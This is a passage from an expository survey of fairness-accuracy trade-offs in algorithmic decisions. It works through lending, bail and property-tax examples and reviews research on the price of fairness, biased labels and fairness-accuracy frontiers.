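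Parity between two groups can cost more than the 11% bound for two parties. At the second bank, a loan in group A takes nothing away from group B, so both groups can have their largest possible gains, 42 and 21, at once. Max-min and proportional fairness would both choose this division, at a price of zero. Demographic parity costs 24% because it compares the numbers of loans rather than what the groups gain from them, and it ends with gains of 42 and 6. A parity condition can therefore choose a Pareto-dominated division, which the two schemes in the theorem never do.

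Parity can eliminate the bank's entire profit. If group B had no strong applicants and a loan to a weak applicant lost 0.7 on average, the loss on each loan in group B would cancel the profit on the loan in group A that it made permissible, so the bank could at best break even. For a different model of selection, *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026) proves that the worst-case loss from a one-off decision can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

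Any such percentage also depends on what counts as zero. If the second bank had fixed costs of 40, demographic parity would cut its profit from 23 to 8. The loss would still be 15 units, but the price of fairness would be 65%.

### The cost as a function of slack

A regulator can also ask for only part of the gap to close. In *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017) measured how much accuracy this loses in models that predict a number, such as the length of a prison sentence. They penalise a model for making different predictions for people from different groups who had similar actual outcomes. Every difference adds to the individual version of the penalty, while the group version lets overestimates for some members of a group offset underestimates for others.

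They then define

PoF(α) = lowest error with at most a fraction α of the original unfairness / lowest error with no limit,

where the original unfairness is that of the most accurate model. A value of 1 means that fairness is free and 1.2 means 20% more error, so this price is on a different scale from the 2011 one. On six datasets, the curve stayed almost flat in some cases and climbed steadily in others.

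Because α is relative to the initial level of unfairness, comparing two curves can mislead. Fitting a separate model for each group never raises the error at a fixed amount of unfairness. But the separate models may start out less unfair, and halving a small amount of unfairness can increase error more than halving a large amount. Berk and colleagues warn that separate models can therefore have a higher price of fairness even when they are the better option.

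When the condition is linear, the general shape of the curve is known in advance. Let V(ε) be the best total when the regulator allows a gap of ε. Take the best rule for a gap of 10 points and the best rule for a gap of zero, and toss a coin for each applicant to decide which rule to use. The combined rule has a gap of at most five points, and its total is the average of the two totals. The best rule for five points must do at least as well, so

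V(5) ≥ ½V(0) + ½V(10).

The same argument works for any two gaps, so V is concave. The shadow price therefore never falls as the regulator tightens the condition, and the last point before exact equality costs at least as much as any earlier one. Concavity also means that closing half the gap costs at most half as much as closing all of it.

At the second bank the shadow price is constant because all the extra borrowers are equally weak. Suppose instead that loans to the 30 best applicants the bank refuses in group B would lose 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.30. The bank would make the cheapest loans first. The first 15 would cost 1.20 in total and the other 15 would cost 3.45, so half of the gap would close for about a quarter of the full cost.

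Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, derived an exact curve for predictions of a number. Their condition is that the whole distribution of predictions should match across groups, and they measure unfairness by the squared distance between the distributions. If a regulator allows a fraction α of the original unfairness, the added squared error is

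(1 − √α)² × the added error at exact parity.

The best partly fair prediction is a weighted average of the most accurate prediction and the best fully fair one, with weights √α and 1 − √α.

Setting α to one half adds only about 8.5% of the extra error that full fairness would. The figure is this low largely because the distance is squared, and halving the squared distance shortens the distance itself by only 29%. Halving the distance corresponds to α = ¼ and adds a quarter of the full extra error, the same proportion as in the loan example. In simulations from *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026), which measured the distance without squaring it, removing almost half the gap also added about a quarter of the extra error.

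*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) uses the same property to estimate the trade-off for yes-or-no decisions, where the curve of lowest error against unfairness is convex. The coin-toss argument doesn't apply to ratio conditions such as predictive parity, which are not convex, or to a bank that has to use a single scoring formula without lotteries.

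### When the outcome tracks the group

Concavity does not determine how high the curve starts. Menon and Williamson (2018), in *The Cost of Fairness in Binary Classification*, traced the cost to the relation between two probabilities: p(x), the chance that someone with features x repays, and s(x), the chance that someone with those features belongs to group A.

A group-blind rule can't apply one correction to members of group A and another to members of group B, but it can apply the average of the two, weighted by how likely the person is to be in each. For demographic parity with two groups of equal size, the best rule is to accept when

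p(x) > c + 4λ(s(x) − ½).

The cut-off is higher for people who appear to belong to group A and lower for people who appear to belong to group B. Each person who gets a different decision as a result adds the distance between p(x) and c to the cost. If p and s are unrelated, the ordinary rule already accepts both groups at the same rate, so λ is zero and no decisions change. If p is high mostly where s is high, the correction raises the cut-off for the bank's best applicants.

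Suppose the second bank is not allowed to use group membership and knows only whether an applicant is strong or weak. Two-thirds of the strong applicants are in group A, compared with 36% of the weak ones, so any preference for strong applicants favours group A. The bank can equalise approval rates only by giving every applicant the same chance of approval, which again leaves it with a total of 8, a loss of 87%.

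Now suppose that each group had 45 strong applicants and 55 weak ones. Lending to the strong ones would again yield 63, and approval rates would already be equal, so parity would cost nothing. This would remain true even if the files contained postcodes that revealed almost everyone's group, because those postcodes would be unrelated to repayment.

In the original bank example, group A has 60 strong applicants and group B has 30. If postcodes revealed group membership perfectly, the bank could achieve parity by lending to weak applicants in group B without also lending to weak applicants in group A. Parity would then cause a loss of 24% instead of 87%, so deleting postcodes to prevent discrimination would increase the loss. A regulator might still want them deleted, because a bank can also use such information to discriminate.

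### Avoidable and unavoidable cost

All these calculations assume that the decision maker finds the best rule, which real methods may not do. Suppose the second bank satisfies demographic parity by cutting its loans in group A to 30, instead of making 60 loans in each group. Its total is then 42, a loss of 21 units. The data and the parity condition make 15 of those units unavoidable, and the other 6 come from a poor choice of rule.

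*Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separates the two parts for trained models. It defines the fairness Pareto frontier, a curve showing the highest accuracy any classifier could reach at each level of slack in the fairness conditions, given unlimited computing power and full knowledge of how features, outcomes and groups are related. The paper attributes the limit set by the frontier to the data (aleatoric discrimination) and a model's shortfall from it to the way developers built the model (epistemic discrimination).

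The calculation uses error rates as its unknowns because searching through every possible classifier is infeasible. With two groups and yes-or-no decisions, there are only eight of these rates, and the usual fairness conditions are linear in them. However, most combinations of error rates are impossible with the available features. For instance, if the features carry no information about outcomes or groups, a classifier must accept everyone at the same rate. Unless the impossible combinations are excluded, the calculation gives accuracy close to 100% under any fairness condition.

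To find which combinations of error rates are possible, Wang and colleagues use a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell about when one source of information is more useful than another. Their algorithm finds the best error rates under the restrictions it has so far, adds the restriction that those rates violate most, and repeats. Each round gives an upper limit on the best possible accuracy, and any working classifier gives a lower limit. On standard datasets the two limits were close, which suggests that new training methods would gain little on these datasets.

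The researchers then deleted 10% of the entries for men in a census dataset and between 10% and 70% of those for women, and filled the gaps with each feature's most common value. They did the same to the records of white and Black defendants in the COMPAS data. As they deleted more entries for women and Black defendants, the frontier fell, and so did the accuracy of an existing method at each level of fairness. A better algorithm can't recover information that is missing from the records, so developers need to collect it. But if the records are good and the model is too simple to describe one group, more data of the same kind won't help, and developers need a different model.

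"Unavoidable" therefore means unavoidable with the features available. Suppose the second bank obtained rent records and learned that half of the weak applicants in each group have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half have a 10% chance. With no fairness condition, it would lend to 80 people in group A and 65 in group B, for a total of 101.5. To reach parity, it would lose least by refusing 15 of the good applicants in group A, reducing the total to 91. The price of fairness would drop from 24% to 10%, and the bank would earn more under parity than it did with no fairness condition before it had the rent records.

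The accuracy of the estimated frontier depends on how well the data measure outcomes. The COMPAS records track new arrests rather than new crimes, so uneven policing can distort the estimate of how many fewer crimes would be prevented under a fairness constraint. A better algorithm or more records of the same kind would not correct this.

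## Measured costs, and cases where the trade-off vanishes

The first well-known measurement of the losses from requiring parity used the Broward County records behind the COMPAS dispute. Corbett-Davies and colleagues worked out which of 3,377 Black and white defendants a court should detain if it held 30% of them, the share with a medium or high COMPAS score. They trained their own model to estimate each defendant's chance of arrest for a violent crime within two years. The model used every feature in the data except race, and adding race did not improve it.

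For each of three fairness conditions, they then found the cut-offs that would prevent the most violent crime while detaining 30% of defendants. They fitted the model and the cut-offs to 70% of the records, tested them on the other 30%, and averaged the results over 100 random splits.

| Condition | Rise in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees who are low risk |
|---|---|---|
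| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional parity, by number of prior convictions | 4% | 10% |

Out of 1,000 defendants, a court following demographic parity would detain 300, including 51 who are "low risk", meaning that the court would release them if it considered only public safety. It would release 51 riskier people in their place. But the safest rule, a single cut-off for everyone, detains Black defendants at more than twice the rate of white defendants, as described earlier.

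A 9% rise in crime can look much smaller when it is measured as a loss of accuracy. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 70 of those released under the safest rule commit a violent crime. A 9% rise means about 6.3 more crimes. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each extra crime also means one more harmless person in detention, so the court makes about 13 more mistakes and its accuracy falls by only 1.3 percentage points. Studies that report accuracy therefore tend to make the loss from fairness look smaller than studies that report crime.

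The records can show how well a rule picks out the people whom police will arrest, but not how much crime detention would prevent. Detention before trial usually ends well within two years, so it would have prevented only some of the crimes in the data. *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick, Panda and Tristan, 2019) also notes that treating these records as the truth assumes that no crime goes uncaught. If police arrest Black offenders more readily than white ones, some of the "riskier" people whom parity releases are not riskier, and the true cost is below 9%. The true cost could also be above 9%, if police solve fewer of the crimes committed in poor neighbourhoods.

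### Costs on benchmark data

Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, compare models on COMPAS data by their accuracy and by the gap between groups, measured as the larger of the differences in true positive rate and false positive rate. Equalised odds requires both differences to be zero. An unconstrained model was 68.1% accurate and had a gap of 24 points. A constrained model that used defendants' actual race was 67.4% accurate and had a gap of 15 points.

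Removing about a third of the gap reduced accuracy by 0.7 points. Closing the rest would probably reduce accuracy more for each point of the gap, since for linear conditions the first part of a gap can be closed with the least loss. The Broward County study required exact equality, which is another reason its losses look higher.

Lin and Booth designed their own method for cases where race isn't recorded, so it estimates race from other features. It reached 67.8% accuracy with a gap of 13 points. Its accuracy advantage over using recorded race is smaller than the variation between random splits of the data. The estimates of race were also weak. Given one defendant from each group, they would rank the pair correctly only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Lin and Booth warn that such errors may limit the protection for the real groups.

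Deleting the features related to race was far worse. Accuracy dropped to 59.5% and a gap of 20.5 points remained. As with the postcodes in the loan example, hiding information increased the accuracy lost for a given gain in fairness.

The loss of accuracy varies much more when the data change. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied one standard tool in eight evaluations, on subjects including criminal justice, lending, health care and education. The tool takes a finished model and gives each group its own cut-off, which is the form the best rule takes under the usual conditions. Narla could calculate the loss of accuracy in five of the eight evaluations, and it ranged from about zero to 15.9 points. The loss varied widely even among three models tested on data about law students. The tool removed 96% to 97% of the gap between racial groups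 in predicted bar exam passes for each model, but accuracy fell by 1.0 point in one and by 14.8 and 15.9 points in the others.

The constraint narrowed the gap between groups' rates in 9 of the 14 cases where the gap was initially more than 20 points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it was initially less than five points.

These numbers need careful reading, because Narla worked alone and used models with default settings. Narla measured the gap between the highest and lowest groups, however small they were, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. When Narla ignored groups with fewer than 30 people, the constraint narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps. The remaining gap came from a model that had almost memorised its training data, and it also narrowed when Narla chose the cut-offs on separate records. Two of the eight evaluations also used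 the same law school data.

The measured losses in accuracy combine the effects of adding a fairness condition and changing the goal. The original models used an ordinary cut-off, but the tool maximised balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome. If 90% of students pass an exam, a model that predicts a pass for everyone is 90% accurate, but its balanced accuracy is only 50%. Changing the goal can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even without a fairness condition, and Narla did not run the test that would separate the two effects. On one set of consumer loans, the tool brought income groups almost level by predicting that about 40% of borrowers in every group would default. The original model had predicted under 4%, and 20% actually defaulted.

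There is even less evidence for the warning about nearly fair models. In one of the three cases, the gap grew from 1.8 to 1.9 points. The other two compared types of business applying for farm loans, and the larger increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points. Before the tool was applied, that model predicted default for about 2% of applicants, which left little room for a gap. The tool raised that share to between 16% and 19%. Measuring a gap before trying to fix it is still sensible, but four cases are too few to establish at what point a fix becomes risky.

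### Four public programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, found almost no trade-off between fairness and accuracy in four settings where a programme could help only a few of those in need. Johnson County, Kansas, could offer mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of returning to jail. San Jose had too few inspectors to visit all of its 4,500 apartment buildings and similar properties each year. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 pupils most likely to drop out, from about 300,000. The fourth setting was a hypothetical scheme, based on public data, to help 1,000 school fundraising appeals at risk of failing.

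They judged each model by its precision, the share of selected cases in which the predicted problem occurred. For fairness, they compared true positive rates, since these show whether people in need have an equal chance of getting help. Every model they tried started with a considerable disparity. In Kansas, the models they would have chosen selected white people who later returned to jail at a rate 40% to 100% higher than Black people who did.

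The researchers then set a separate cut-off for each group, keeping the total number of places fixed. They chose the cut-offs using data from one period and tested them on a later one, as a real programme would have to. The true positive rates of Black and white people in Kansas became almost equal. In all four settings, precision changed by at most one percentage point, which in Kansas would be five of the 500 places.

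Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that scarcity may explain this. A programme with few places has a high cut-off, and people who need help are common on both sides of it. A small change in the cut-offs then replaces one person likely to need help with another who is almost as likely. The researchers expect larger trade-offs where programmes have more places, or where the features predict much less well for one group. Their evidence for the scarcity explanation is limited, because they found no trade-off at any number of places they tried in the Kansas programme.

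The choice of fairness condition may matter as much. Equal opportunity, unlike demographic parity, always allows a perfect predictor, so the loss of accuracy from imposing it can disappear as models improve.

### When the records are wrong

All these studies score decisions against recorded outcomes. If the records are biased against one group, a constraint can appear to reduce accuracy while actually improving it.

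Suppose a lender wants to make the fewest mistakes and considers a bad loan no worse than turning away someone who would have repaid, so it lends to anyone who is more likely than not to repay. Groups A and B each have 90 promising applicants, 60 of whom would repay, and 90 unpromising ones, 30 of whom would. The best rule is to lend only to the promising applicants in both groups. But the lender's records for group B list a third of the people who repaid as defaulters.

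| Kind of applicant | Repaid in group A | Really repaid in group B | Recorded as repaid in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 promising | 60 | 60 | 40 |
| 90 unpromising | 30 | 30 | 20 |

According to the records, fewer than half of the promising applicants in group B repay, so the lender refuses everyone in that group. By its own count, it makes 120 mistakes, 60 in each group. It actually makes 150, because it turns away 90 people in group B who would have repaid, not the 60 it counted.

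Now suppose a regulator requires equal opportunity. If the lender refused everyone in group B, it would have to refuse everyone in group A too, and its recorded mistakes would rise to 150. It makes fewer recorded mistakes by lending to the promising applicants in both groups, who include two-thirds of the recorded repayers in each (60 of 90 in group A and 40 of 60 in group B). The lender now records 130 mistakes and concludes that the fairness requirement has added 10, but its actual mistakes have fallen from 150 to 120.

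Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, prove a general version of this result. They assume that the best rule accepts the same share of each group and is wrong equally often in each, with its errors spread at random, so the groups' true base rates are equal. The records may mislabel or omit some of group B's successes, but this must not depend on how promising the person looked. The constraint works in the example because the clerks' errors lower the number of recorded repayers in group B without changing the share of those repayers who were promising.

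Group A must also be large enough, and the outcome predictable enough, to keep the lender from refusing everybody. If group B is at most a quarter of the population and the best rule is wrong less than a third of the time, equal opportunity recovers the best rule no matter how many of group B's successes are mislabelled or missing, as long as some remain. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the theorem to any distribution of applicants, provided the most accurate rule is still fair in reality and meets a further robustness condition.

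Wick and colleagues observed the same reversal in simulations based on COMPAS data. They generated unbiased labels and then corrupted them. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones. They assumed in the simulations that true outcomes are unrelated to group membership, and they say their conclusion does not apply where that assumption is false.

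Much depends on this assumption. If the lender's records were right after all, and only 40 of the 90 promising applicants in group B would repay, the same constraint would raise the true number of mistakes from 120 to 130. The files can't show which situation is the real one, so anyone making the label-bias argument needs evidence from elsewhere. Blum and Stangl give the example of alleged crimes that different groups commit at similar rates but for which police arrest them at very different rates. Such evidence has to be found for each case, and a difference in recorded outcomes could also reflect real disadvantage.

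Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, attribute the trade-off to the features instead. They assume that the labels are correct but that the features are noisier for the disadvantaged group. For example, a test score might measure ability less accurately among pupils who had no chance to prepare. The noise makes it harder to tell successes from failures in that group, and equal opportunity then reduces accuracy in at least one group. They prove that there are always "ideal" distributions of features for which a fair rule is also the most accurate one, but removing the noise wouldn't necessarily produce those distributions. More practically, they show when collecting extra features would better separate successes from failures, as the rent records did at the second bank.

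Even when the records are biased, a constraint helps only if it matches the form of the bias. In the lending example, equalised odds would forbid the best rule, which lends to 30 of the 90 recorded defaulters in group A (33%) but to 50 of the 120 in group B (42%). The rates differ because the records count some of group B's repayers as defaulters. Demographic parity would lead to the best rule here, although Blum and Stangl describe it as inadequate for mislabelling. Mislabelling doesn't change how many applicants are promising, so the best rule still accepts half of each group.

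The results are different if people are missing from the records. Suppose reliable borrowers in group B often went to another bank, so this lender has files on only a third of them. It would then have files on 50 promising applicants and 70 unpromising ones. The best rule would accept 42% of the people on file in group B and 50% in group A, so it would violate demographic parity. It would now satisfy equalised odds, since defaulters are all on file and the rule accepts them at the same rate in both groups.

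Other remedies, such as giving some records more weight than others to make up for the bias, have similar limits. Blum and Stangl prove that suitable weights work in their model if successes are only mislabelled or only missing, but not always if the records have several faults at once. For example, mislabelled successes and missing failures can cancel out, so that group B's recorded success rate is exactly right and there seems to be nothing to correct. In the experiments in *How to be fair?* (2024), however, weights corrected an unrepresentative sample but not biased labels.

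In simulations by Wick and colleagues, every fairness method except their own failed when the training sample was unrepresentative. Their method penalises differences between groups' average predictions in a large set of people whose outcomes are unknown, so it relies less on the flawed sample. But it assumes that the groups' averages should be equal, and if they shouldn't, it will do harm by pushing them together.

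### Property taxes

Sometimes accuracy and fairness improve together without any constraint. American counties tax homes in proportion to their estimated value, but assessors often know little beyond basics such as floor area and age, so their estimates tend to be too close to the local average. Suppose the tax rate is 1%, and an assessor values a $100,000 house at $130,000 and a $500,000 house at $400,000. The owner of the cheaper house pays 1.3% of its real value and the other owner pays 0.8%. The tax is regressive because it takes a larger share of the value of cheaper homes, and more accurate estimates would make it less so.

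Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, tested for a trade-off between accuracy and fairness using 26 million home sales in 2,844 counties. They built two simple models for each of 2,059 counties, one with three facts about each property and the other with up to 12 more. Adding the extra facts significantly changed both accuracy and fairness in 908 counties, and improved both in 907 of them.

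A second experiment combined existing assessments with public census data about each neighbourhood, which assessors could do now. Both measures changed significantly in 238 of 1,619 counties. Both improved in 229 of these, while in the other nine one improved and the other worsened. In most counties, however, neither experiment significantly changed both measures, so the success rates of 99.9% and 96% describe only the counties where both changed significantly.

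The improvement isn't automatic, as assessment appeals show. In Cook County, Illinois, owners of the most expensive fifth of homes appealed four times as often as owners of the cheapest fifth. A successful appeal usually lowers the assessment, and if it corrects a real error, the estimates become more accurate overall. But when most corrections go to owners of expensive homes, the tax becomes more regressive.

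This study also defines a fair assessment as one proportional to the home's value, rather than defining fairness as parity between groups. A perfectly accurate model would therefore be perfectly fair, whatever the groups' circumstances. The researchers treat the sale price as the home's value, though prejudice among buyers may depress prices in Black neighbourhoods. They argue that moving assessments towards sale prices would still help owners there, because many of them currently pay too much tax.

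Smith and colleagues compare their models with simple ones and with current practice, both of which could be much improved. They accept that an assessment office already making the best use of its data might have to choose between accuracy and fairness.

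## The shape of the trade-off between two groups' errors

Most of the studies above compare one overall total with one gap between groups, which hides how each group fares. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm Design*, track the two groups' errors separately. A group's error is the average loss from decisions about its members, such as the share of those decisions that are wrong. They show that the trade-off takes one of two shapes, depending on the information available to the decision maker.

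### Rules as points on a graph

Every decision rule can be plotted as a point, with group A's error on the horizontal axis and group B's on the vertical. Rules closer to the bottom left are more accurate. The two errors are equal along the 45-degree line through the origin, so rules closer to that line have more equal errors.

The achievable points form a convex set. Choosing between two rules by lottery gives each group a weighted average of its errors under the two rules, so every point on the line between two achievable points is achievable.

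Liang and colleagues define the fairness-accuracy frontier as the achievable points that no other achievable point dominates. One point dominates another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the errors is no wider, and at least one of these three is strictly better. The frontier includes the choices of a utilitarian, who minimises total error, a Rawlsian, who minimises the larger of the two errors, and an egalitarian, who minimises the gap. The ordinary Pareto frontier ignores the gap and contains the points from which neither group's error can fall unless the other's rises.

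Three points determine the frontier's shape: the best point for group A, the best point for group B, and the fairest point, where the gap between the groups' errors is smallest. The information is group-balanced if each group has the lower error at its own best point, which usually puts the two best points on opposite sides of the 45-degree line. It is group-skewed if the same group has the lower error at both best points.

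### Balanced information

Suppose a third bank counts all wrong decisions equally and may not use group membership. It has 100 applicants in each group and two documents about each applicant, a bank statement and a rent record. Half of the applicants have a good statement and half have a good rent record, and having one is unrelated to having the other. In group A, 80% of applicants with a good statement would repay and 20% of those with a bad one, while the rent record does not predict repayment. In group B, 70% of applicants with a good rent record would repay and 30% of those with a bad one, while the statement does not predict repayment.

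| Rule | Mistakes in group A | Mistakes in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Go by the statement | 20 | 50 |
| Go by the rent record | 50 | 30 |
| Use the statement for a random 40% of applicants and the rent record for the rest | 38 | 38 |
| Ignore both documents and refuse everyone | 50 | 50 |

The frontier is the straight line between the points in the first two rows. It crosses the line of equal error at 38 mistakes in each group. Refusing everyone also equalises the errors, but with 12 more mistakes in each group.

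More generally, when information is balanced, nobody who cares only about accuracy and equality of errors has a reason to raise both groups' errors to close a gap. Suppose a rule is not on the Pareto frontier and group B has the higher error. If the bank makes at least 38 mistakes in group A, it also makes at least 38 in group B, so the rule with 38 in each is better. If it makes fewer than 38 in group A, it can keep that number fixed and reduce mistakes in group B until it reaches the frontier. Group B's error is still higher at that point, so the gap has narrowed. For example, the bank could move from 35 mistakes in group A and 45 in group B to 35 and 40.

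Two groups can be balanced even if one is more predictable than the other. Here the best document for group A is more reliable than the best one for group B, but the groups are balanced because rules that are good for one are bad for the other. Liang and colleagues give the example of frequent changes of address, which might be a good sign in high-income borrowers, who move for better jobs, and a bad sign in low-income borrowers, who move because of evictions.

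### Skewed information

The second bank's information is skewed. Its error counts 2 for each default and 1 for each refused applicant who would have repaid, in line with that bank's stakes. If it lends to all strong applicants and no weak ones, its error per 100 applicants is 32 in group A and 41 in group B. This rule gives the lowest error in both groups, because a strong applicant is equally likely to repay in either.

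If the bank does not use group membership, it can narrow the gap only by refusing strong applicants. Group A has twice as many of them, so its error rises twice as fast. Refusing a random three-sevenths of all strong applicants brings the error to 50 in both groups. The frontier runs from (32, 41) to (50, 50), and each step toward equal errors makes both groups worse off.

A utilitarian or a Rawlsian would stay at (32, 41). Moving to equality adds 27 to the total error and closes a gap of 9, so it appeals only to someone who would accept more than three units of added error to narrow the gap by one. Some people may accept such a trade. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects sometimes chose a more equal division of money that left everyone with less. Whether that preference is defensible is a moral question.

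In other skewed cases the two groups have different best points. The frontier then begins with an ordinary trade-off between the groups and slopes upwards only after it passes the disadvantaged group's best point. Skew is likely when the same features are more accurate for one group, as when hospitals keep better records of richer patients. Liang and colleagues examined two healthcare datasets. One was skewed and the other was a borderline case of balance, with both groups' best points on the line of equal error. Two datasets are weak evidence of which shape is more common.

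### Using or banning group membership

If the bank may use group membership, it can choose each group's error separately. At the second bank, any error from 32 to 94 in group A can go with any error from 41 to 97 in group B, so the achievable set is a rectangle. Its bottom-left corner is (32, 41), as before. Using group membership doesn't lower either group's smallest possible error, because the bank could already reach that minimum by applying the group's best rule to everyone. But the bank can now equalise errors at 41 by refusing about 13 strong applicants in group A, without affecting group B.

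A ban on using membership therefore makes no difference to a utilitarian or a Rawlsian at the second bank, since (32, 41) remains available. An egalitarian there has to accept 50 mistakes in each group instead of 41. At the third bank, a ban is worse for all three. With membership, that bank could judge group A by the statement and group B by the rent record, making 20 and 30 mistakes, or equalise at 30. Every point on its frontier without membership is worse than some point on its frontier with membership.

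Liang and colleagues prove a version of this for the case where a regulator controls the inputs and a decision maker who cares only about accuracy chooses the rule. The regulator can ban an input, blur it or add noise to it. In 1997, for instance, administrators at Berkeley grouped applicants' law school test scores into bands before passing them to the admissions committee. A regulator with this power can bring about any point on the frontier that the decision maker prefers to having no information. When both groups' best points are among these, excluding group membership makes every regulator worse off if and only if the two points lie strictly on opposite sides of the line.

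The effect of banning an input such as a test score can depend on whether group membership may be used. Suppose half of the applicants in each group would succeed at a university, and a test identifies them perfectly in group A but is right only 60% of the time in group B. A university that uses the test makes no mistakes in group A and is wrong about 40% of group B. Without the test, it has no information and is wrong about half of each group, so an egalitarian regulator would ban the test to equalise the error rates. If the regulator could use group membership, it could instead add noise to group A's scores until they were also right 60% of the time, which would make the error rate 40% in each group.

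Liang and colleagues infer that the US Supreme Court's ruling against race-conscious admissions gives some fairness-minded universities more reason to drop tests. The noise also raises a legal puzzle, because two applicants with the same answers could have different chances of admission because they belong to different groups, even though the admissions rule itself would not use an applicant's group.

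### Estimating the frontier from data

All of this assumes the decision maker knows exactly how features and outcomes are related in each group. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, developed statistical tests for large samples. A convex set is fully described by how far it extends in each direction, so they estimate that distance for every direction and use the estimates to reconstruct the frontier.

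One of their tests checks whether an existing algorithm lies on the frontier. This matters in American discrimination cases, where an employer can defend a hiring practice that disadvantages a group by showing that the business needs it. The challenger can still win by showing that another practice would meet the same need with less disparity. If the algorithm lies off the frontier, that is evidence that such an alternative exists.

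Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, study smaller samples. They assume that one linear formula predicts an outcome for both groups, and they measure error as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A planner chooses how much weight to give each group's error, and varying the weights traces out the frontier when information is balanced. In this setting, information is always balanced if outcomes are equally noisy in the two groups.

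Their main finding is that limited data can shift a lot of error from one group to the other while barely changing the planner's total. Suppose the best value of a coefficient is 0 for group A and 10 for group B, and each group's added error is the square of the distance from its best value. A planner who weights the groups equally wants a value of 5, which adds 25 for each group. If the data give an estimate of 6, group A's added error rises to 36 and group B's falls to 16, but the average rises only from 25 to 26. The weighted total is at its minimum at the planner's chosen point, so small mistakes hardly change it, but neither group's own error is at its minimum there.

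The best way to collect data depends on what the planner already knows. If a lender has application forms from everybody but repayment records from only a few, it should collect more repayment records from the group to which it gives more weight or whose repayment is harder to predict. If it also has to learn how applicants' features are distributed, and the groups' ideal formulas are very different, it should sample the groups more evenly. In simulations by Fallah and colleagues, the best share of the sample for the more heavily weighted group moved towards one half as the groups' formulas diverged.

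They also prove a bound on the estimation error that holds along the whole frontier at once, so the guarantee still applies if a planner looks at the estimated curve before choosing the weights. The bound is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the sample sizes, so halving it takes about four times as many records from each group.

### Other ideas of justice

People might want to equalise things other than errors. Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, plot the decision maker's utility against a fairness score based on the average benefit to each group's members. The score can be the gap in average benefit between groups, as an egalitarian would want, or the average benefit of the worst-off group, following Rawls. It can also give extra weight to disadvantaged groups or measure whether every group reaches a minimum.

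They prove that for any such score, if rules may differ by group, every rule on the frontier uses a single cut-off in each group. But the cut-off can be an upper limit, so that the rule selects people whose probability of success is below it. Baumann had found the same under predictive parity. Wilms and Heitz show that this can also happen when a positive decision helps some recipients and harms others.

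The example could describe a medical treatment with severe side effects. Treatment is worth +1 to a patient who has the disease and −1 to one who doesn't. The clinic gains 1 for treating an ill patient and loses 0.5 for treating a healthy one, so it wants to treat anyone whose risk of having the disease is above one-third. Patients benefit on average only if their risk is above one-half. The average risk is 45% in one group and 62.5% in the other, so the sicker group benefits more from treatment.

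To narrow the gap in benefit, the clinic raises the cut-off in the healthier group, which spares some people a harmful treatment. It lowers the cut-off in the sicker group, which harms people who are probably healthy and so reduces that group's average benefit. Once the gap has fallen to 0.18, the clinic is treating everyone in the sicker group. To narrow it further, the clinic must refuse some of them, and it loses least by refusing those most likely to be ill. Refusing a patient with a 90% risk loses the clinic 0.85 and removes 0.80 of benefit, a loss of 1.06 per unit of benefit removed. Refusing a patient with a 60% risk loses it 0.40 and removes only 0.20, a loss of 2 per unit.

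This perverse result comes from using the gap as the score. Under a Rawlsian score, the clinic would have no reason to harm the sicker group, because doing so doesn't help the healthier one. For scores based on the average benefit of all a group's members, upper limits can arise only if a positive decision changes from harmful to helpful at some success probability between 0 and 1.

The frontier depends only on the payoffs, the fairness score, the group sizes and the distribution of success probabilities in each group. An auditor can therefore compare any system with the frontier, however the system was built. The theorem covers one fairness score at a time, so it doesn't apply to equalised odds, which combines two.

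### Choosing the wrong people

Favier and Calders (2024), in *Cherry on the Cake*, make a broader argument against treating fairness as an optimisation problem. In their terms, a rule cherry-picks if it accepts someone while refusing a more promising member of the same group. They show that simply looking for the best rule can lead to cherry-picking, though researchers usually describe it as a trick by a hostile decision maker, as Dwork and colleagues did.

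In the main example, a college has to make the women it admits graduate at the same rate as the men, and it won't change its decisions about men. Suppose 75% of the men graduate, and the college would like to admit 100 women, 90 of whom would graduate. It could bring the women's rate down to 75% by lowering its standard and admitting another 100 women, each with a 60% chance of graduating. It could also reach 75% by admitting just 20 more women who are certain to drop out.

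If each place costs the college 0.8 of what a graduate is worth to it, the college makes a net loss of 10 on women by lowering the standard and 6 by admitting the 20 certain dropouts. It would do better to admit no women and lose nothing, which Favier and Calders note is also the best answer in their own version. The college would also gain by admitting fewer men, so the example depends on its refusing to reconsider how many men it admits.

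Their theorems are more reassuring than the example for the most common fairness conditions. Under demographic parity, equal opportunity or equal false positive rates, there is always a best rule that doesn't cherry-pick. This holds for any performance measure that never falls when a rule gets more decisions right, which extends earlier results by Corbett-Davies and colleagues.

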